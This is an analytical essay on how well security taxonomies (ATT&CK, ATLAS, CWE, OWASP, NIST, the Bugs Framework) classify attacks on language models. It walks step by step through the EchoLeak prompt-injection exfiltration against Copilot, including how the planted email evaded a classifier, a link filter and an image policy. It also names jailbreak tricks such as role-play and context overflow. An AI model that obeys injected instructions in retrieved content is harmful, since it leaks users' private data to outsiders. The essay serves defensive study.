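# Attack taxonomies for language models: do their categories fit the failures?

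## What an attack taxonomy is and what makes its categories useful

An attack taxonomy sorts the ways people break into computer systems or make them misbehave. Defenders use taxonomies to compare incidents, find gaps in their protection and share lessons from past attacks. Conventional computer security has two well-established taxonomies, both from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK catalogues what attackers do, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues types of flaws in products. Both now have extensions for language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

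Attacks on language models are hard to classify because they usually consist of ordinary text, which can be worded in endless ways. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, calculate that 50 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can make about 10^250 different passages. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but an attacker can still change the topic and much of the wording of an attack while keeping whatever makes it work, so no list of known attacks can cover them all. People who build taxonomies hope that the wordings fall into a manageable number of kinds, but they disagree about what the kinds are. Of the more than twenty public collections of attack text that Damianakis and Psounis surveyed, none used a standard set of categories. Some mark each text only as an attack or harmless, while others attach free-form descriptions.

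### The basic terms

In ATT&CK, a tactic is an attacker's goal, a technique is a way of reaching it, and a procedure is a specific use of a technique. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on ATT&CK describes the tactic as the "why" and the technique as the "how", with password theft as the example. The attacker wants credentials (tactic), so he copies them from where the operating system keeps them (technique) by running a particular script against a particular Windows process (procedure). MITRE counts three techniques in that one procedure, because scripting and tampering with a running process are techniques too. So even in a conventional taxonomy, a single event can fall into several categories.

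CWE's two terms describe the product, not the attacker. A weakness is a type of flaw that can lead to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw in a particular product, and it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The spare key under the doormat at number 12 is a vulnerability, an instance of the weakness of leaving keys under doormats. The definition of a weakness in MITRE's *CWE Glossary* is deliberately loose. It covers any condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities "under certain circumstances", which includes weaknesses that nobody ever exploits.

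A developer first trains a language model to predict the text in an enormous collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow the developer's rules. A jailbreak is input that gets the model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse.

Prompt injection is attacker text that a model treats as an instruction, overriding the instructions of the application or the user. It is possible because applications combine the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any fetched material, such as a web page or an email, into one run of text, and the model does not reliably distinguish which parts it should follow as instructions. In a direct injection the attacker is the user, while in an indirect one the attacker plants the text in something the model will later read on someone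 else's behalf.

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's own safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's instructions override someone else's. An attack can therefore be one without being the other. Making a customer-support bot recommend a competitor or a translation tool write computer code is an injection but not a jailbreak, because safety training doesn't teach models to refuse those things. In the "grandma" exploit, the user asks the model to play a grandmother who recites forbidden material. This is only a jailbreak if the model has no system prompt, because there is no instruction to override. Some attacks are both, such as hidden text on a web page that diverts an assistant from its user's question into writing something it should refuse.

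### EchoLeak

A real attack helps to distinguish these terms. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers an employee's question by first retrieving relevant emails, files and chats, then passing them to a language model with the question. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could use Copilot to steal company data by sending a single email. They named the attack EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their own account of it.

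The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like office correspondence. Nobody has to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the retrieval step brings up the email along with the company's own material. The model treats sentences in the email as instructions, picks out sensitive information from the rest of its context, and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads images automatically, so it requests the address, and the data ends up in the log of the attacker's server.

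Microsoft had safeguards at three points along this path, and the attack got past each. A classifier looked for injected prompts, but the email's instructions were worded for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. A browser policy limited which sites images could load from, but one Microsoft service on the permitted list would fetch outside addresses on request. Only the classifier was specific to language models; the other two safeguards failed in ways familiar to web developers.

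The finders called the attack "zero-click" because the victim clicks on nothing. But in their case study, *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, since otherwise nothing would retrieve the email. Ravia's team improved the odds of retrieval by writing one long email that touched on many workplace subjects.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. The record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts did not think the damage spread beyond the affected component or that an attacker could alter anything. On 20 February 2026, Microsoft changed the weakness type from command injection (CWE-77) to the broader category of injection (CWE-74), according to the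 change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

Aim Security demonstrated that EchoLeak worked against a real product, which is serious, but there is no known victim. That fits poorly with Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case in which somebody weaponised a prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production system. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the attack as an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen other products. He and Ravia agree on the facts of the case but disagree about whether the attack is of an old kind or a new one, and that depends on what makes attacks the same kind.

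### Carving at the joints

Good classification is usually compared to skilled butchery. In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation), Socrates praises dividing things by classes "where the natural joints are", rather than breaking the parts as a bad carver does. Philosophers have adopted the phrase to distinguish classifications that follow existing divisions from those that cut across them.

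Zinc is a standard example of a category that matches a real division in nature. "Culinary vegetables" is not an arbitrary category, but it reflects what cooks want and little about plants. Jade is a more instructive case because it looks like a natural category, but the name covers two distinct minerals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains. Somebody who works out the chemistry of one piece may therefore be wrong about the next. The same encyclopedia lists support for inferences from examined members to unexamined ones among the usual marks of a natural kind.

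On one reading of Plato's phrase, a category sits at a joint when its members share a cause. Richard Boyd developed a version of this idea from the late 1980s onwards. He argued that many kinds are clusters of properties kept together by some underlying mechanism. Members have most of the properties, but no single property is essential. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses biological species as its example of the view. A robin that cannot fly is still a robin, and common descent helps explain why it has the other traits of robins.

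Nelson Goodman had approached the question through prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence about the other men there. For these purposes, at least, "copper" is projectible and "man in this room" is not. Goodman traced the difference to the words people had used for prediction in the past, not to hidden causes. On Boyd's account, what holds for some members of a category carries over to the rest because the same mechanism produces it in all of them.

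John Dupré takes a different view, which he calls promiscuous realism. He holds that the world has countless real, cross-cutting similarities and differences, and that which ones are worth naming depends on what somebody is trying to do. For example, gardeners call the calla a lily, although botanists do not put it in the genus *Lilium*. Dupré considers both groupings legitimate and thinks both track something real. The butcher's image may even support his view. *Plato's joints* examines actual animal joints, as a butcher and as a biologist would see them, and concludes that there is no single natural division of a body into skeletal parts.

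We may not need to choose between these readings when classifying attacks, because how much the causes matter depends on the purpose of the classification. An agency that publishes yearly statistics can use categories with no common cause behind them, as long as everyone counts the same way. A developer who wants to repair a model needs categories whose attacks share a cause, since a repair has to act on a cause. This is roughly why asking several narrower questions about a taxonomy is more useful than giving a single yes-or-no verdict.

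### Five tests

Two people who sort the same case independently should choose the same category. Where they don't, a count of cases by category partly reflects the labellers' habits. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues looked at security products whose detection rules carry ATT&CK labels. They took 37 threats (pieces of malware, attacker groups, individual vulnerabilities) that at least two products had rules for, and found that vendors labelled them in ways that were "equally-valid but inconsistent". More careful labelling would not remove this inconsistency, because the differing labels are equally valid. Even basic terms can be applied inconsistently. Reddy and Gujral give DAN, a role-play jailbreak of ChatGPT, as an example of prompt injection, but on Damianakis and Psounis's definitions it would count as one only where it overrode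 the instructions of an application or a user.

A taxonomy should also have a place for every case without relying on an "other" category, which can hold anything. A stricter rule would allow exactly one place per case, as in the Linnaean classification of animals, where no organism belongs to two species. Attacks on language models mostly fail this stricter rule, because real attacks usually combine several techniques, as Damianakis and Psounis found. They treat this as a fact about attacks rather than a defect in the taxonomy. That seems right, since a case only needs to fit somewhere, even if it fits in several places.

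Goodman's question is whether findings about some members of a category project to others. If a defence stops ten attacks of a certain kind, it will probably stop an eleventh that its designers never saw, provided the category is like copper. If the category is like jade, which is two different minerals, the designers may have learned about only one of them, and the eleventh attack may belong to the other. Agreement on how to sort attacks doesn't ensure that findings will project. Everyone could agree on sorting attacks by the day of the week on which they happened and still learn nothing from Monday's attacks about next Monday's.

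A projectible category may still not point to a remedy. CWE classifies weaknesses at several levels of detail, and MITRE describes a "base" weakness as one with enough detail to infer methods of detection and prevention. Ravia wants AI security to have categories that specific, and gives an example from older software. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The term describes the problem well enough, but engineers needed the narrower category of stack overflows, which happen in one region of memory, before they could develop the stack canary. This is a known value placed in that region, which the program checks for damage before it continues. Ravia wants an equally narrow category for what happened in EchoLeak, where text from outside an organisation directed the model to data from inside it.

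Last, a taxonomy must be able to classify new attacks, because one that needs a new category for each attack is just a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that fast-mutating micro-organisms require new classifications, and that people may change their behaviour in response to how others categorise them. Similarly, attackers constantly produce new variants, and an adaptive attacker, who observes a defence and changes the attack in response, has every reason to learn the defender's categories and find attacks that fall outside them.

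### What passing looks like: SQL injection

Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A website might paste whatever a visitor types into a search box directly into an SQL query. If a visitor searches for the name O'Reilly, the query fails, because an apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text in SQL. The database treats "O" as the whole text and tries to read "Reilly" as part of the command. An attacker can exploit this by following the apostrophe with a condition that is always true, which can return the entire table. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the CWE entry for this weakness, defines it as constructing an SQL command from outside input without neutralising the elements that could change the command.

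The standard remedy is the parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with blanks and supplies the values separately. The database parses the command before it fills in the values, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as data, including any apostrophes.

Labellers should agree about this weakness because the definition depends on whether outside input can become part of the command, which is visible in the program. This is inferred from the definition, without a measured rate of agreement to support it. GCVE's *CWE-89* lists 27,427 vulnerability records under the entry, though some are probably duplicates because the database pools several sources. A flaw that resembles SQL injection but involves another query language fits into the broader classes above this entry.

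Findings about SQL injection in one program carry over well to others. In 2008, according to MITRE, attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single attack string that worked against many different programs. The defence also carries over, because a parameterised query protects a program regardless of what the attacker types. The category has lasted for nearly thirty years, through new programming languages and tools. MITRE's entry lists Hibernate, a library that lets Java programs access databases, both as a possible protection against SQL injection and as the setting for a variant of it. MITRE added the variant under the existing definition without having to rewrite the scheme.

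SQL injection has not gone away. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a *Secure by Design Alert* after attackers used such a flaw in a file-transfer product against thousands of organisations. CISA criticised manufacturers for still shipping the defect two decades after it became common knowledge. Developers can tell from the category how to prevent the flaw, but some don't take those steps.

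Prompt injection is named for its resemblance to SQL injection. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who publishes as David C, thinks the resemblance is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), he writes that a SQL database already distinguishes commands from data, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to respect the marks, but the model has no built-in distinction to enforce, so he doubts that prompt injection will ever have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has. If he is right, "injection" names two different flaws, and the remedy for one does not work on the other.

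### Five ways of classifying

There are at least five ways to sort the failures of language models. Sorting by technique, as ATT&CK and its extensions do, groups attacks by what the attacker did to reach a goal. Sorting by weakness, as in CWE, groups them by the type of flaw in the product that let the attack through. Damianakis and Psounis sort by construction, meaning how the text of an attack is built, apart from what the attacker requests and how the text reaches the model. A fourth approach, from research on jailbreaks, sorts attacks by failure mode, meaning what went wrong in the model's safety training. The fifth sorts by disposition, a tendency of the model to act in a certain way across many situations, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

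## The case for cataloguing techniques

A catalogue of techniques starts from what attackers did. An analyst reads an account of a break-in, picks out the attacker's actions, and assigns each to a general method. For example, Windows keeps logs of activity on a computer and includes a program, wevtutil, for managing them. An intruder who clears the logs with wevtutil is using a technique that ATT&CK lists as Indicator Removal. One of the detection rules that Virkud and colleagues examined flags wevtutil when it runs with a command starting with "cl", except for a couple of patterns typical of ordinary administration.

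Cataloguing techniques works for conventional attacks because an attacker's methods are harder to change than the details of a particular attack. An intruder can rename a file or move to a new server in minutes, but there are a limited number of ways to clear the logs, and most of them leave traces that a detection rule can match.

The current version of ATT&CK, from October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Phones and industrial control systems have their own, smaller catalogues. The 2022 version that Virkud and colleagues used had 14 tactics and 191 techniques, so the number of techniques has grown by about a fifth in four years. MITRE also reorganises the catalogue occasionally. In April 2026, it split the tactic Defense Evasion, which had included log clearing, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE,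 *Updates*, April 2026).

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a common language for defenders, based on real-world observations. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) says more concretely that defenders read their adversaries' playbooks, then build rules that detect the actions in them and controls that limit the damage. Neither MITRE nor Sundar claims that cataloguing techniques explains why systems fail.

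### ATLAS

MITRE and Microsoft started a similar catalogue for machine learning in 2020, and MITRE relaunched it a year later as ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that traditional security models remain essential but miss some attacks on AI systems. ATLAS therefore reuses 14 tactics from ATT&CK and adds two. AI Model Access covers gaining access to the model, whether through a public website or by holding a copy. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as building a stand-in for the target to practise on.

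*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 attack by Microsoft's red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to find flaws). The team sent an internal model enough queries to build a working copy of it. They looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, then used them to make the real model approve requests for computing resources that it should have denied.

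ATLAS is growing much faster than ATT&CK. It had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025), and the July 2026 release has about 101 and 77 (MITRE, 2026). The number of case studies rose from 33 to 57 between September and May. It's unclear whether MITRE is working through a backlog, especially of attacks on agents, or whether attacks on AI keep needing new categories.

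Each technique has a grade for the evidence behind it. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research setting, Demonstrated means somebody has shown it working on a realistic system, and Realized means attackers have used it.

ATLAS divides prompt injection into Direct, Indirect and Triggered, according to how the text reaches the model. In a Triggered injection, a user's action or an event in the victim's system sets off an instruction that the attacker planted earlier. The Jailbreak entry has no subdivisions. Its description lists nine common strategies, such as role-play, encoding the request and escalating gradually over several messages, but none has its own identifier. The same entry covers attackers who alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which requires access to the weights but no clever wording.

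### Other lists

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its top ten list of web security risks, also publishes one for applications built on language models. Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition since 2023, as Damianakis and Psounis note. Because the list is organized by risk, it mixes attacks with their consequences. The 2025 edition lists disclosure of sensitive information separately from prompt injection, although prompt injection can cause it, and EchoLeak would fall under both. OWASP's list for agents, from December 2025, starts with goal hijacking, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do.

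In its 2025 report AI 100-2, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks on generative models mainly by the attacker's objective. One objective is "misuse enablement", which means getting around restrictions on what a model will help with. Most jailbreaks therefore belong in this category.

A kill chain lists the stages of an attack in order. The promptware kill chain, which Ben Nassi, Bruce Schneier and others proposed in 2026, treats malicious prompts as a kind of malware. In this chain, prompt injection gets the attacker into the system, and jailbreaking then gains them extra privileges. ATLAS similarly lists jailbreaks under both Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion.

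HackAPrompt was a public competition in 2023 to make models produce a set phrase, and its organisers listed 29 techniques from the entries. In one of these, context overflow, contestants made the prompt so long that the model had no room to add text after the phrase, as it otherwise tended to do. This depended on how little text the models of 2023 could handle at once, so a list of observed tricks can go out of date quickly when the models change.

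### Jailbreaks as cyber-attacks

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) tried to connect jailbreaks to conventional security more directly, by assigning each jailbreak to one of 14 classes of cyber-attack, such as malware, phishing or privilege escalation. They combined each of 125 plain harmful requests with 912 sets of rewording strategies from an existing collection of jailbreaks, which made 114,000 prompts. In their example, the plain request is for a program that deletes files in cloud storage. The reworded version is an order to explain the steps as if teaching a student, and it includes the first words of the answer.

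Six small open models voted on the class of each plain request, and all 912 rewordings kept the class of the original request. The class therefore depends only on what the attacker asks for. A request for help with a phishing email counts as phishing, whatever technique the attacker uses on the model. These labels could help a company estimate the harm from a successful jailbreak, but they don't record how the attacker got past the safety training, which a developer would need to know. Requests that matched no class went into "Others".

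The classes did help predict whether rewording would get a prompt past a safety filter. When Hossain and colleagues tested a small filter, it tended to classify reworded requests about password cracking, backdoors and privilege escalation as harmless, but it still flagged most of those about malware and data theft. This may only reflect which words that filter had learned to associate with danger.

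### The argument for techniques

One argument for extending ATT&CK's design to language models is that defenders need shared names for what they see. Another is that records of what attackers did are better evidence than theories of why models fail, which are still speculative. A third is that agents act on ordinary computer systems, where old attack techniques apply unchanged. The last is that attackers reuse what works, so knowing past attacks helps stop future ones.

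The easiest argument to accept for a catalogue is that attacks need shared names. According to CyberDefenders, descriptions of attacks on machine learning were scattered across academic papers, company blogs and conference talks before ATLAS, each with its own vocabulary. Naming techniques also lets defenders rehearse them. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripts that stage a prompt injection against a company chatbot and let the user choose which model to attack.

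But names only help if people use the same ones. Damianakis and Psounis find that ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Even that distinction could be lost in practice, since ATLAS lists "direct" and "indirect" as sub-techniques. Virkud and colleagues left sub-techniques out of their study because the vendors didn't commonly record them. If vendors treat ATLAS the same way, their alerts will label both kinds of attack "prompt injection".

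Records of attacks are good evidence that those attacks are possible, whichever theory of model failure is right. Prompt injections, for example, exist outside laboratories. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 prompt injections, and a Google measurement showing a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026.

However, much of the evidence in ATLAS comes from researchers rather than attackers. MITRE based the generative AI entries it added in 2023 on cases that users or security researchers had discovered. One was PoisonGPT, a demonstration that somebody could modify a language model to return false facts. Researchers also discovered EchoLeak, which has no known victims. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but it is weaker evidence of what attackers will choose to do, and ATT&CK is useful because it records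 what attackers have been observed doing.

The evidence grades should help with this, though MITRE doesn't seem to apply them consistently. In the July 2026 release, deepfake-assisted phishing has the lowest grade, Feasible, even though its entry mentions a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million.

A catalogue of attackers' actions also leaves out failures that need no attacker. Language models sometimes invent the names of software packages that don't exist. ATLAS has one entry for searching for such names and another for publishing something malicious under them. The model's error appears in these entries only as background, although it may be the better thing to fix. MITRE notes that different models have invented the same names, so an attacker may be able to use a name found with one model against users of another.

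Agents fit the catalogue better. An agent that reads files, runs commands and sends email is working on ordinary computers, so an attacker who controls it can search a configuration file for passwords much as in any other intrusion, and defenders can reuse their existing rules. According to ATLAS, agents commonly have more permissions than a normal user account, so old techniques may do more damage through them. ATT&CK, in turn, added AI-focused techniques in its October 2026 release.

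"Unchanged" is slightly too strong, though. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* includes a new entry for invisible Unicode characters, which attackers can use to hide malicious code that a script then reconstructs and runs. ATLAS's entry on prompt obfuscation covers a similar trick, such as text in the same colour as its background, but the model reads the hidden text directly, so a defender who looks for a reconstruction script won't find one.

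### When wording costs nothing

Attackers reuse what works. Willison had seen EchoLeak's pattern in a dozen products before it appeared in Copilot. The structure of the attack carried over, from the planted instructions to the private data in a web address. An attack's wording is much easier to change than its structure, and this is the main doubt about classifying attacks on language models by technique.

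An implementation, a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique, is a useful level between the technique and a single procedure. Implementations of log clearing are fairly easy to tell apart, because running wevtutil and deleting the log files by hand make the computer do different things. A defender who has a rule for one knows that the other still needs a rule.

Text doesn't come with divisions like these. Hossain and colleagues produced their 114,000 prompts mechanically, and it would be absurd to call them 114,000 techniques. ATLAS avoids that by labelling them all as jailbreaks. But a label that stays the same under any rewording can't distinguish the rewordings that matter. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions seemed addressed to the employee. Under ATLAS, the attack would be an indirect injection whether the email addressed the employee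 or the AI, but this difference presumably determined whether the classifier caught it.

One could count a rewording as a new implementation only when it changes how the model or its safeguards respond. That seems like the right criterion, but it is laborious to apply because someone has to test each version on a particular system, and the result may not hold for another. With log clearing, an analyst can usually tell whether an implementation is new from what the operating system does.

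Finding wording that works also takes effort. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt injection competitions achieved their objective. Still, an attacker often loses very little when a prompt fails, and a program can generate the next one. The premise that attackers reuse what works therefore holds much better for an attack's arrangement than for its wording.

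ATLAS has an entry for the wording of attacks, *LLM Prompt Crafting*, which covers writing prompts that get past a system's defences. That could describe almost any attack on a language model. MITRE also maintains D3FEND, a catalogue of countermeasures that links attack techniques to defences through the things they both act on, such as files and processes. D3FEND's page for *LLM Prompt Crafting* lists no such things. It is hard to think of anything to list there except "text", though the page is open to contributions and the gap may close.

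### EchoLeak in ATLAS

ATLAS's definitions fit EchoLeak roughly as follows, though this is an unofficial interpretation. RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) is the general name for Copilot's method of looking up documents before it answers.

| Step in the attack | ATLAS technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes a long email on many subjects so that Copilot will retrieve it | Retrieval Content Crafting | Resource Development |
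| The email joins the material that Copilot searches | RAG Poisoning | Persistence |
| The email's wording gets it past the classifier | LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Defense Evasion |
| Copilot follows the instructions in the email | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Execution |
| Copilot puts sensitive data into an image's address, and the browser requests it | LLM Data Leakage, LLM Response Rendering | Exfiltration |

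Some of these labels are debatable. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question, so a labeller could reasonably choose Triggered over Indirect. Nothing in the email needed to be hidden or encoded, so Prompt Obfuscation fits only if addressing the instructions to a human counts as obscuring them.

Defenders still learn much from the labels. MITRE added the retrieval entries to ATLAS in March 2025, three months before EchoLeak became public, so ATLAS already covered the steps that seemed most novel. The labels also divide the attack into steps that a defender can try to block one at a time, by controlling which emails Copilot can retrieve, what else it can read while answering, and where the browser may send requests. Zenity Labs, a security company that has contributed techniques to ATLAS, recommends breaking attacks into steps for this reason.

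The distinction between direct and indirect injection is also useful for testing. To test for direct injection, MITRE advises submitting malicious instructions through the user's own interface. For indirect injection, it advises planting them in outside content that the system will process, then checking what the system can do as a result. A tester who followed the advice on indirect injection with Copilot would at least have examined the right kind of input.

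The labels are less helpful for making repairs. ATLAS lists validation as a mitigation for direct, indirect and triggered injections, and repeats the same sentence for each, saying that validation can prevent them. This is too optimistic if David C is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. EchoLeak also depended on what Reddy and Gujral describe as a chain of bypasses, some of which exploited ordinary mistakes in the link filter and the browser policy. Developers know how to fix such mistakes once they have identified them. But ATLAS's entry for exploiting internet-facing software covers bugs, glitches and design flaws alike, so the label doesn't identify which mistake to fix.

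## The case for cataloguing weaknesses

CWE is meant to identify the mistake to fix. Suppose a website lets visitors download files from one folder by typing a file name. If the program doesn't check the name, a visitor can type "../", which means "the folder above this one", and reach files elsewhere on the server. One intruder might take passwords this way and another customer records. An analyst using ATT&CK would label the two break-ins by what each intruder did, but both exploited the same CWE weakness, path traversal (CWE-22). Both attacks fail once the program checks that the requested file is in the right folder.

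### From pillars to variants

CWE's weaknesses form a tree with four main levels, according to MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. A pillar, at the top, is the most abstract kind of mistake. A class is more specific but usually independent of any language or technology. A base weakness, the next level down, is detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it. A variant, at the lowest level, usually involves one language or technology.

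One branch of the tree starts from the pillar Improper Neutralization (CWE-707), which covers failures to make data safe before passing it on. The class Injection (CWE-74) is below it and covers cases where outside input changes the meaning of what another component interprets. Code Injection (CWE-94) is a base weakness in which the input becomes part of a program's code. Eval Injection (CWE-95) is a variant in which the program passes the input to a function such as "eval", which runs text as code.

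Advice to neutralise data properly is hard for a developer to act on, while advice not to run a visitor's text through "eval" is easy to follow but prevents only that one mistake. MITRE therefore marks every entry with a recommendation on whether to use it for labelling vulnerabilities, and it discourages using many abstract ones (MITRE, *2025 key insights*, 2025).

### One repair for many attacks

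Alec Summers, who leads CVE and CWE at MITRE, argues in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns* (2026) that if the same mistake keeps producing vulnerabilities, treating each one as a separate event eventually costs more than correcting the mistake. Fixing a class of weaknesses can "eliminate entire categories of future vulnerabilities", which also means fewer alerts and patches. He concedes that security teams busy with current attacks are hard to persuade, and that they can't do this work without engineers' time. He suggests starting with the weaknesses that are most frequent or most harmful in an organisation's own systems.

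A CISA review of two years of exploited vulnerabilities gives some support for cataloguing weaknesses. It found that six weaknesses map to 26 ATT&CK techniques (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*). A defender who works from techniques may need detection rules for all 26, while a developer has six kinds of mistake to avoid. The comparison is rough, because attackers can often carry out a technique without any of those six weaknesses.

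The review also found that 41.5% of the exploited vulnerabilities belonged to types that security experts had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier, such as path traversal and hard-coded passwords. So the same mistakes do recur, as Summers believes, even when developers have long known how to avoid them.

### Finding the root cause

To repair a weakness, somebody has to identify it correctly. Irena Bojanova, who has led the Bugs Framework at NIST since 2014, thinks CWE makes this too difficult. In *BF Expressive Power*, she writes that many CWE descriptions are imprecise or unclear about causes. She also finds gaps and overlaps between entries, and warns that filling a gap can create a new overlap. Her examples include CWE-502, which covers programs that rebuild stored data from an untrusted source. Its description mixes checking whether data has the right form with checking whether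 its content makes sense, which she treats as separate operations.

These problems can lead to wrong labels. In CVE-2018-5907, a program failed to check its input, so a number grew too large for the space that held it, and the program overran a block of memory. The US National Vulnerability Database labelled this as integer overflow, which is the middle step. Bojanova considers the missing check the root cause.

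In the Bugs Framework, an analyst describes each weakness as a cause and an operation that together produce a consequence, written ⟨cause, operation⟩ → consequence. The consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, forming a chain that begins with the bug a developer has to fix and ends with a failure such as leaked data.

Heartbleed, a famous flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows how this works. A computer could send a server a short "heartbeat" message, state how long it was, and receive the same message back. The server didn't check the stated length. If somebody sent a few characters and claimed to have sent thousands, the server returned those few characters along with whatever came next in its memory, up to 64 kilobytes at a time. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* breaks this into three weaknesses:

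| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code | Verify the stated length | The stated length doesn't match the data |
| Wrong size | Move the pointer (the program's marker of a place in memory) | The pointer passes the end of the data |
| Pointer past the end | Read | The server reads memory that isn't part of the message |

The resulting failure is exposure of information. The developers fixed the bug by adding the missing check, so that the server compares the length of the whole message with the length of what arrived. The National Vulnerability Database labels Heartbleed CWE-125, out-of-bounds read, which describes only the last row of the table. Bojanova also considers the label too broad, because it covers reading past either end of a block of memory.

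Bojanova explains in *NIST Bugs Framework (BF)* that the framework's classes can't overlap because no operation belongs to more than one. She calls the framework a "periodic table" of bugs, though it is still unfinished. Applying it to prompt injection would be interesting because it isn't obvious which operation went wrong. The application joined its instructions to outside text, as its developers intended, and the model predicted the next token, as it always does.

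Even Heartbleed's root cause can be named in more than one way. A length check would have stopped the leak, and so would a memory-safe programming language, which prevents reads past the end of a block. Somebody maintaining OpenSSL would reasonably call the flaw a missing check, while somebody choosing a language for the next encryption library might reasonably call it an unsafe read.

Assigning each flaw to a single class is an old problem. *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) says that a taxonomy should give every flaw exactly one place, so that designers can anticipate flaws and see which kinds are most common. Bishop and Bailey tested three existing schemes on two security flaws and found that analysts could classify both flaws in several ways under every scheme. The class depended on the analyst's viewpoint, and even a more careful analyst would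 have had to choose a viewpoint.

### Unused entries and MITRE's replies

Another complaint is that CWE has entries nobody needs. In *Has CWE Jumped the Shark?* (February 2025), Jericho counted 265 entries out of 965 (27%) with no known vulnerability attached. One was for path traversal with four dots instead of the usual two. He concluded that CWE had "lost its way a bit" and that the US government should cut its funding or end it.

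The figure probably overstates the problem. MITRE's website listed 940 weaknesses at the time, 25 fewer than the download, so the extra entries may have been withdrawn ones. Jericho acknowledges that many vulnerabilities have no CWE label. He counted CWE-1427, for prompt injection, as unused, but GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists a record from eight days before his post that uses the label. The record describes a flaw that let attackers read private issues on the software platform GitLab.

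Summers's account of how organisations use CWE suggests that an entry can be useful without appearing in any public vulnerability record, although four-dot path traversal may not be the best example. Developers use CWE in training, coding guidelines and tools that scan programs for mistakes, including private programs whose flaws never receive CVE numbers.

MITRE accepts some of the criticism about wrong labels. Summers told Help Net Security that newcomers often label a vulnerability by its impact instead of its cause, and that language models trained on bad labels reproduce them faster. When MITRE compiled its 2025 list of the most dangerous weaknesses, it set aside 9,468 vulnerability records, 24% of the total, to check their labels, according to MITRE's *2025 methodology* (2025). A keyword search had flagged many of these as possibly mislabelled, so 24% isn't an error rate. Summers is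 encouraged that labellers are choosing more base weaknesses and variants than before.

CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, also addresses some of these complaints. It lists 956 weaknesses, and MITRE can now mark two entries as overlapping (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). MITRE calls such overlaps uncommon, so it evidently disagrees with Bojanova about how widespread they are. Entries can also now list which aspects of a weakness they concern, such as a behaviour or a type of technology. This should make it easier to see how two neighbouring entries differ, but an analyst still has to decide which of the two weaknesses caused the vulnerability.

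### The entries for AI

Version 4.20, from April 2026, introduced a list of 17 weaknesses that matter for AI products. Only four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039 covers systems that recognise images, sounds or other complex data but mishandle inputs that somebody has altered to fool them.
- CWE-1426 covers products that don't properly check what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427 covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions.
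- CWE-1434 covers models with settings that make errors unacceptably common. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token.

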